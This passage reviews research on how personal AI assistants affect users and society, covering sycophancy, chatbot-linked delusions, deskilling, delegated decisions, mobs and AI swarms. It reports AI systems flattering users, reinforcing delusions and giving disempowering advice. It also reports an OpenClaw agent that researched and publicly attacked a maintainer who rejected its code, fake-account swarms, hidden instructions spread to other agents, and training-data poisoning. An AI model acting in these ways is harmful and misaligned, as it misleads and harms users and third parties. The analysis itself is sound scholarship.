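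The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. They had already released two of these, covering 1,604 people, in 2025. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a critical AI for eight rounds. The table shows how far the affirming version moved people's answers on 7-point scales, compared with the critical one.

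| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. People trusted the affirming AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but did not make it less effective at convincing them they were right.

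The results depend heavily on what the sycophantic AI is compared with. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, so part of the difference may have arisen because the critical AI made people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with neutral advice in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Flattery may therefore do less damage than the table suggests. But a neutral assistant still fails a user who is in the wrong, because a frank friend would have told them so.

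In the experiment on real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured only what people intended to do, and we don't know how many friendships such advice would end.

### How a long conversation can build a delusion

In rare cases, people have lost touch with reality during intense use of a chatbot. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", though most reported cases involve delusions, meaning beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, and few involve hallucinations or disordered thinking. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes three common themes: people believe that they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths about reality, that the AI is conscious or a god, or that the AI loves them back.

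Most of these cases begin with everyday use, and the beliefs grow gradually. Suppose a man asks an assistant about physics and mentions an idea of his own:

1. The assistant calls the idea promising and develops it, adding technical terms and connections that he had not thought of.
2. He returns with the improved version. The model continues from the conversation so far, which now treats the idea as sound, so its next answer is likely to build on it further.
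3. He asks whether he is deceiving himself. The assistant reassures him, and he takes this as an independent opinion although it came from the same conversation.
4. His wife and colleagues object. He finds them less understanding than the assistant, stops discussing the idea with them, and gives up sleep and work to continue.

Each step makes the next more likely. The first three resemble the Bayesian account of sycophancy, in which users treat evidence chosen to suit them as a fair sample. In the fourth, the user loses contact with people who could have corrected them. Au Yeung and colleagues note that patients in these reports withdraw from other people but remain intensely sociable with the AI, whereas people with established psychotic illnesses often lose the desire for company.

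Tests of models support parts of this sequence. One benchmark found that models often abandon their position within a few turns when a user keeps pressing them. A second benchmark simulated conversations based on media reports of delusions. Every model tested reinforced the delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the turns where it was needed. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

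The evidence about patients is much weaker, because it consists mainly of news stories and individual case reports. These cannot show whether the chatbot caused the illness, worsened it or became its subject. For example, someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night because they are already ill.

Psychiatrists disagree about whether to make this a separate diagnosis. A recognised name would help doctors notice cases, give researchers common criteria and put pressure on developers. But it could also turn a handful of anecdotes into an official illness, imply an unproven cause and add to patients' stigma. Doctors can already record AI use under existing diagnoses as something that triggers or prolongs an illness. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open but recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about their use of technology. That would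 provide much of the missing evidence without a new diagnosis.

Nobody knows how many cases there are. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure can include people whose illness ChatGPT did not cause, and false alarms are as much a problem here as in OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment. Health records could give a better answer, because the number of weekly users has tripled since February 2025. If chatbots were a common cause of psychosis, first episodes should have become noticeably more frequent, especially among heavy users.

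### Communities that shut out other views

People can also deliberately use AI to keep outside ideas away. Parents who want to raise their children in a strict faith already choose the children's schoolbooks, films and friends. This takes constant effort, the substitutes are often worse than what they replace, and the children eventually leave home. An AI could do much of this work. It could teach calculus superbly and never mention evolution, write gripping novels that share the community's values, and check every message a child receives.

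AI could make isolation more attractive as well as easier. If it produces more addictive media and makes manipulation cheap enough to aim at everybody, parents will have better reasons to fear the outside world. If it also creates enough wealth to support people who don't work, children without ordinary qualifications will lose less by staying in an isolated community. And if people live far longer, the elders who set the rules may never give up control to a younger generation. A group of Christian homeschoolers, for example, could keep teaching young-Earth creationism for a thousand years.

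Even people who think carefully, with a good AI to help them, may not want their beliefs to fit the evidence. Many religious believers care more about their faith than about believing whatever they would believe if they were better informed. If one assistant told them that their faith was unfounded, they could switch to another. The experiments on sycophancy only partly support the idea that people prefer assistants that agree with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three assistants, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, and the rest chose one that stayed neutral or challenged them. But the participants were seeking personal advice, and people may want more agreement about their religion.

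Developers could refuse to build such assistants, and their published rules ask models to be honest and objective. But an operator can usually limit what an assistant discusses, so a church could have its assistant leave out evolution without telling it to lie. If a developer's rules were too strict, the church could adapt an openly available model. Making a model express a community's views consistently may be harder than it sounds. Gab's Arya often gave only left-leaning arguments despite its advertised Christian values, though further training could probably correct much of this.

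A more serious difficulty is that the community would have to keep its members away from every other assistant for life. A member might try an honest one out of curiosity, and a patient conversation could begin to change their mind. The community could answer that a filter able to block swindlers can block this assistant too, since both are strangers trying to change what a member believes.

Whether the filter works depends on who controls it. Parents control a ten-year-old's devices, but an adult can buy another phone. If adults are afraid to do so because their family would disown them, the main barrier is the family, as it was before AI. Governments could require all assistants to present other views, but officials would then decide which ideas people must hear. The United States, which gives parents wide freedom to homeschool, might well reject such a rule.

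The thousand-year scenario also requires AI to remain under human control, power and wealth to stay widely shared, and governments not to intervene. A closed childhood requires none of this, because parents could set up a filtered tutor and a message monitor with today's models, and the child would have no say. Researchers could look for early signs of this by testing the AI tutors that homeschooling families use and asking whether the children still meet adults and other children with different beliefs.

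## Loss of skill and independent judgement

Practical dependence means being less able to do or decide things without the assistant. Unlike emotional dependence, it can develop in someone who has no feelings about the assistant at all. Take a junior lawyer who starts asking an assistant to draft contracts:

1. The assistant writes the drafts, and they are good.
2. The lawyer writes fewer contracts alone and so gets less practice.
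3. The lawyer's unaided drafting gets worse, or never becomes good in the first place.
4. Drafting alone now feels slow and hard, so the lawyer hands over the next contract more readily.

The sequence can stop at several points. If the assistant makes the lawyer attempt each clause before correcting it, the lawyer keeps practising. A lawyer who checks every draft closely also keeps some of the skill, though finding a fault in a clause is easier than writing the clause well. The loss may do no harm if lawyers never again need to draft a contract unaided.

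When people do good work with an assistant, it shows only what they and the assistant can do together. To measure dependence, researchers have to take the assistant away and compare how well its users work without it with how well people who never had it work.

### Taking the assistant away

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, roughly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), those with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

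*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar experiments on American adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants solved a series of problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

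| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (within chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI, including many of its weakest members, but only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people on easy problems beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

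The experiments mostly show the effect of missed practice, along with some loss of willingness to try, since people don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution each time they made a mistake, while many of those with AI had copied answers. People's pay also did not depend on their answers, so they could skip problems without losing money. They might persist longer at something that mattered to them.

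In the second experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. This suggests that hints preserve learning, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 12% who had the AI but said they did not use it solved 89%, so more able or determined people probably relied on it less. The three easy problems at the start were unlikely to reveal such differences.

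Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Working alone would then feel like more effort, which would make handing over the next task more attractive. Their experiments did not test whether people do hand over more, because participants never got the assistant back. The experiments also do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months.

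*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform from the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. The study compares problems that were easier for AI to solve with harder ones, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Because students weren't assigned to use AI, it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, but it is better evidence of what happens when students can use AI for years.

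### Doctors before and after AI

Students may never acquire a skill, and professionals can lose one they already have. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way. It also notes that the season, a general trend or a change in the patients could explain the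 fall. For instance, once the software was available, doctors may have chosen a different kind of patient for colonoscopies without it.

A later Norwegian trial withdrew the software from everyone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the period in which they used the software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

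| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

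The Norwegian result is reassuring but inconclusive. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their normal improvement over more than a year could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures after the software was removed. A stronger trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups without it.

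### Why the tutor trials disagree

An AI tutor is supposed to stop the sequence by making students practise. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. The reports are Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a study at the University of Maryland.

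| Place | What students got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor | Maths scores 0.26 SD higher |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | The Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from the site without the tutor |
| Maryland, 30 university instructors | An optional study assistant on the course website | Grades 0.37 SD lower among sections of the same course |

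Students in the Maryland study used the assistant too little for it to have caused the whole estimated drop in grades. The estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole effect came from that 15%, one or two sessions with a chatbot would have had to lower a user's grade by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

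Something else must explain most of the difference. Instructors may have changed their courses once they knew students had an assistant. With only 30 instructors, a few who graded strictly or set little online work could have shifted the averages. That could also account for the drop of 0.90 SD in online participation, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments. The trial is therefore poor evidence that using a tutor harms learning. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

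The assistant also did little tutoring. It answered questions directly by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The Tennessee students seldom used their tutor, which probably explains why it added so little. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers led the sessions, so using the tutor did not depend on students choosing to open it. Students there may also have had less help to begin with, whereas every Maryland student could already use ChatGPT.

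Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that human oversight improves students' engagement with AI tutors but not their achievement. What students do during the session also seems to matter. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried an AI maths tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school students and retested them a week later. The most encouraging results came when students used the AI and had to master each exercise before starting the next. Even these gains were only marginally significant, and mostly on material the students had practised.

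Voluntary practice can reach more students when teachers choose the problems. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of 6,000 students in an Arizona school district solved at least two problems a week with a tutor called Goblins. These students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar students who used it less or not at all, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

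The strongest evidence that AI can improve the skills people have without its help comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students then mostly sat supervised exams with pen and paper. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors that planned the lessons and wrote the exercises themselves produced the same gains as human tutors on the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study.

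Unlike most personal AIs, all these tutors were designed to teach. A student whose course tutor gives only hints can open ChatGPT in another window and ask for the answer. The trials show that the technology can teach, but not that people who use an assistant to get their work done will learn from it.

### Handing over personal decisions

Judgement is harder to test than skill with fractions, because a decision about a marriage or a career has no agreed correct answer. The largest study of the subject, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), instead examined how people hand such decisions to an assistant. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

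By one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, a woman who wants to save a local forest but is short of time might ask an assistant to write her comment to the planning office. If the comment misstates her position and she submits it, her action does not fit her values, even though her beliefs and values have not changed.

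A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

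| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild dependence. Regularly leaving significant decisions to the assistant counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, with users saying things like "I can't get through my day without you".

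These averages include many programming conversations, where the problem rarely arises. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. At that rate, such conversations are a regular part of using an assistant for personal advice.

Many of the conversations about actions involved personal messages. Some users asked "what should I say?" over 50 to 100 exchanges, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". They appeared to send these messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one. In one group of about 50 cases, users reported sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

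About 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) contained signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets. But the study did not compare the chatbot's advice with human advice, and people also regret messages their friends helped them write.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their values, but this is partly because regret counted as one of the signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

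This matters for post-training that relies on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues used a preference-predicting model, of the kind used in such training, to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the training signal did not encourage the problem but would not correct it either.

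Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the new models alone cannot explain it. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. The data are not enough to identify the causes. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles, or they may have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

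The study measured how often people hand over decisions, which is the first step in the sequence. It looked at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgement declined. Testing that would require a removal experiment, in which regular users go without an assistant for some weeks and then report how they made their decisions and whether they stand by them.

### Calculators, maps and assistants

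People have always given up skills to tools, and have mostly been better off for it. Sharma and colleagues accept this, but think losing a skill disempowers someone if, and only if, they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense, because they can still get where they want to go.

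The objection holds only if the tool is available when the person needs it and the skill isn't needed to learn another one. GPS is nearly always available, but a company can withdraw an assistant at short notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An adult who has finished with algebra can safely leave fractions to a calculator, but a child who does so may never learn algebra, as Liu, Christian and colleagues argue.

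People also need to be able to notice when an assistant is wrong. A driver can see that a map is leading them into a lake, but someone who can no longer read a contract or compare flights has no similar warning. Unlike a calculator, an assistant may also favour a sponsor. Loss of skill could therefore make people easier to manipulate, even if the assistant does most tasks better than they ever did.

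Assistants take over more of each task than earlier tools did. A calculator multiplies the numbers, but its user still has to work out what to multiply. An assistant can identify the problem, solve it and write an email reporting the answer, which leaves the user with less to practise.

As assistants become more accurate, the argument that users can do without the skills they lose gets stronger for technical work, because there are fewer errors to catch. It does not get stronger in the same way for personal decisions. Long before chatbots, letter-writing manuals offered ready-made declarations of love, but readers still had to choose a letter and handle the reply. A better assistant may write a kinder message ending a relationship, but the user still has to know whether they want to end it.

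## Crowds and mobs coordinated through assistants

Mob behaviour means many people, or their assistants, acting against a target or in a rush because others are doing the same. Personal AIs could make mobs more common by making it easier to join in. An assistant that can write a user's private messages can also write complaints to a regulator, for thousands of users in one afternoon. Assistants could also set off mobs by giving many users similar advice at once, and people could use AI to run fake accounts that look like a crowd.

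### How a crowd grows or stalls

Many people will join in something risky or tiring only once enough others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others they must see acting before they join. The threshold depends on the costs and benefits of joining. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as more people take part, so cautious people join late or never.

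Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, and the riot would end there. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

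More generally, let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already taking part.

An assistant that finds the right form, drafts the complaint, files it and reminds its user of the deadline makes joining easier, which lowers the user's threshold. Suppose assistants lowered every threshold in the stalled crowd by just one. The two people who were waiting for two others would now need only one, and the riot would spread from one person to all 100.

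Real crowds are probably less sensitive than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, assume that people sometimes act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it. The chance that someone takes part is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m determines how strictly people stick to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, one of the values they used, each person with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining the lone rioter anyway. One missing person therefore seldom stops the crowd, and its size depends more on how willing people are overall. If so, assistants would matter mainly by making everyone a little readier to act.

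Assistants could also make crowds grow faster. In Granovetter's example, people join the crowd one at a time. If each person took an hour to notice and respond, everyone would have joined after about four days, which leaves time to correct a false rumour. Agents that checked every minute and acted without asking their users would need less than two hours. So far, only a small minority of users have an agent that works around the clock.

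Assistants reduce the effort of collective action but not the danger, since users still risk arrest. They will therefore probably increase complaints, hostile reviews and boycotts more than street violence. They would probably mobilise people who already agree with the cause, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### When many people get similar advice

A rush can start without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of withdrawing their savings on a given day. On average, 100 people do so. How much that number varies from day to day depends on whether the customers' decisions are linked:

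variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

Here n is the number of customers, p is each one's chance of withdrawing, and r is the correlation between any two customers' decisions. If customers decide independently (r = 0), the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10, and the bank will hardly ever have more than 130 withdrawals in a day. If r is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100.

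A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two customers, but it could mean that about 90 of 10,000 customers withdraw their money on 99 days out of 100, and about 1,090 do on the remaining day. On that day, their assistants all read the same alarming story and advise caution, which raises each customer's chance of withdrawing from 0.9% to 10.9%.

A larger bank would be no safer. With a million independent customers, it would expect 10,000 withdrawals a day with a standard deviation of about 100, or 1% of the average. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation would be almost 10,000, again about as large as the average. Once queues form, other customers have a reason to join them, and the threshold model then applies. The same calculation applies to panic buying, because shops do not stock enough rice for all their customers to buy it on the same day.

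No well-documented bank run or bout of panic buying has yet been traced to assistants. The closest evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that firm rules in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and what share was spam, but that the agents largely ignored softer guidance. In ACES, a mock shop, a single update to Gemini reversed its preference for products in the bottom row. One change by a platform or developer can therefore shift the behaviour of many agents at once.

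People can ignore advice, and assistants that know their users will not tell them all the same thing. News broadcasts already reach many people at the same moment, so only the correlation that assistants add would be a new risk. Researchers could estimate that added correlation by giving many realistic user accounts the same worrying news about a bank and counting how often each assistant recommends withdrawing money. Similar advice could also prevent a bank run, if every assistant explained that the customer's deposits were insured.

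### Crowds of fake people

A crowd can also consist partly or wholly of fake people run by AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Older bots were fairly easy to detect because they often posted the same text at the same time, whereas each member of a swarm could have its own slang, posting hours and history.

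In the threshold model, fake accounts are extra participants with a threshold of 0. A single fake rioter would have restarted the crowd that stalled, because the two people waiting for two others to riot would then have seen two rioters. Swarms could also harass a journalist or politician with abuse that looked spontaneous, and the target might withdraw from public life before anyone discovered that the crowd was fake.

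The main reason to doubt the effect of AI swarms is the record of earlier campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which just 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits on such operations, because human staff are expensive and slow to adapt. But cheaper and better posts do not guarantee a wider audience, because a swarm would still have to get real people to follow its accounts or get the platform to recommend them.

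The article presents the harms it describes as conditional, and it mentions trends that could reduce them, such as growing scepticism towards unverified content. But if sceptical people stop believing that online crowds are real, genuine protesters will find it harder to show how many they are, and their opponents can dismiss them as bots.

A false crowd might also influence people who never see it, through their assistants. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people read. The articles appear to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models. A model trained on enough of this material could present a manufactured opinion as a common one.

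### Agents on their own social network

At first, agents on Moltbook seemed to be organising themselves. Within days, they had founded a religion devoted to crustaceans and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined how much of this was the work of people.

The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which typically activates each one at regular intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while orders from a person would make its timing less regular. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting in close coordination, wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened.

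Timing is imperfect evidence, because an agent that activates without posting also leaves irregular gaps. But other findings support the same conclusion. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, style and topics. It also reports that people used agents to run large spam campaigns and to spread hidden instructions aimed at other agents.

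Left to themselves, the agents did not act much like a mob. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed about 185,000 active agents until October. As a discussion grew, it attracted more replies to the original post but very few longer exchanges. *Form Without Function* found that agents rarely argued or returned each other's attention. As a crowd builds, its members respond to one another, but these agents mostly reacted separately to the same post. The number of active agents also fell, from a peak of about 124,000 a week to less than a tenth of that.

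Moltbook is better evidence that one person can run dozens of accounts than that agents form mobs by themselves. Its agents mostly lacked lasting memory and goals of their own, so later ones may behave differently.

### An agent that attacked a programmer

The best-documented agent attack on a named person involved only one agent. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Early in 2026 he rejected a code change submitted by an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of "gatekeeping", as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog.

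The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. They said they had set it up to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and that they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file contained the description "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, so it is unclear who wrote each line.

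According to an activity log on The Shamblog, the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This suggests that no person was typing the agent's posts, but the operator could still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator's account can't be verified, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people often exaggerate what agents do by themselves.

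Even if the agent chose its target, its human operator had given it the means to publish, declined to check what it wrote, and kept it running for six days after the attack. Requiring the operator's approval for any public post about a named individual would probably have prevented the attack, or at least made clear who was responsible.

The case involved only one agent, but it shows how little effort an attack can now take. If thousands of people gave their agents similar personalities, whatever led one agent to attack someone might lead many others to do the same, without any coordination. Nobody has documented an attack like that.

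### Floods of comments to public bodies

People have already used AI tools to send large numbers of comments to government agencies. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region considered rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. It expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although an item on its agenda usually attracts no more than a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

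The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it. A person therefore planned and directed the campaign, but how much AI contributed is unknown. It may only have varied the wording of letters that real people agreed to send.

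It is also unclear how many of the senders were real. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of them, and only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about the comments sent in their names, though some people may have clicked a button and forgotten doing so. If those five were a random sample, the share of senders who would say they knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, a believable rate for a genuine campaign. The company denies sending anything without consent.

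People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, the regulator covers more than 17 million residents. Even 20,000 genuine emails would therefore have represented about one resident in 850.

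In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules at issue (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). A similar campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, and residents told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments submitted in their names.

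A British service called Objector shows how the same technology can serve real individuals. It reads a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objecting and writes a letter, a speech for the planning committee and even a video. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill, reports that a couple from Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. Each objection starts with a resident who wants to object, so the service makes it easier to take part rather than creating a false crowd. It could still overwhelm a planning office, and it helps people object for bad reasons as well as good ones.

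### Protecting legitimate crowds

The threshold model applies to strikes, petitions and voting as much as to riots. Suppose 100 tenants would each complain about a dangerous boiler, but only if one neighbour did so first, so nobody starts. An assistant could ask each tenant privately whether they would sign a joint letter if ten others did, and send it only once enough had agreed. The tenants would be real people with a true complaint who had chosen to act together, though the company that neglected the boiler might see them as a mob.

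Schroeder and colleagues also think personal AIs can legitimately help people who lack time or language skills take part in politics, provided that the AI is disclosed and impersonates nobody. People with disabilities may benefit as well. Rules against mobs therefore need to distinguish helping someone speak from pretending to be someone else.

California tried to do this in a law signed on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). Under the law, an AI system is not a "person" entitled to comment or request records under the state's open-government laws. People may use AI for their own participation if its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to make it look as though a person contacted an agency when they did not.

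Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill before lawmakers added the protection for people who use AI. They argued that bulk comments are often legitimate and that officials cannot reliably tell who used AI without questioning people. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, so checking identities could frighten some away. A journalist who uses AI to request the same records from hundreds of agencies might also exceed "ordinary" volume.

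The ban on impersonation is easier to defend than the limit on volume, because it applies only to people who use AI to deceive an agency. A campaign in which 20,000 residents each approve one AI-drafted letter should remain lawful. Agencies could check large campaigns by asking a random sample of senders whether they approved the message. About 400 replies would give a margin of error of five percentage points, though people who ignore the request might differ from those who answer. Senders would not have to say whether they had used AI.

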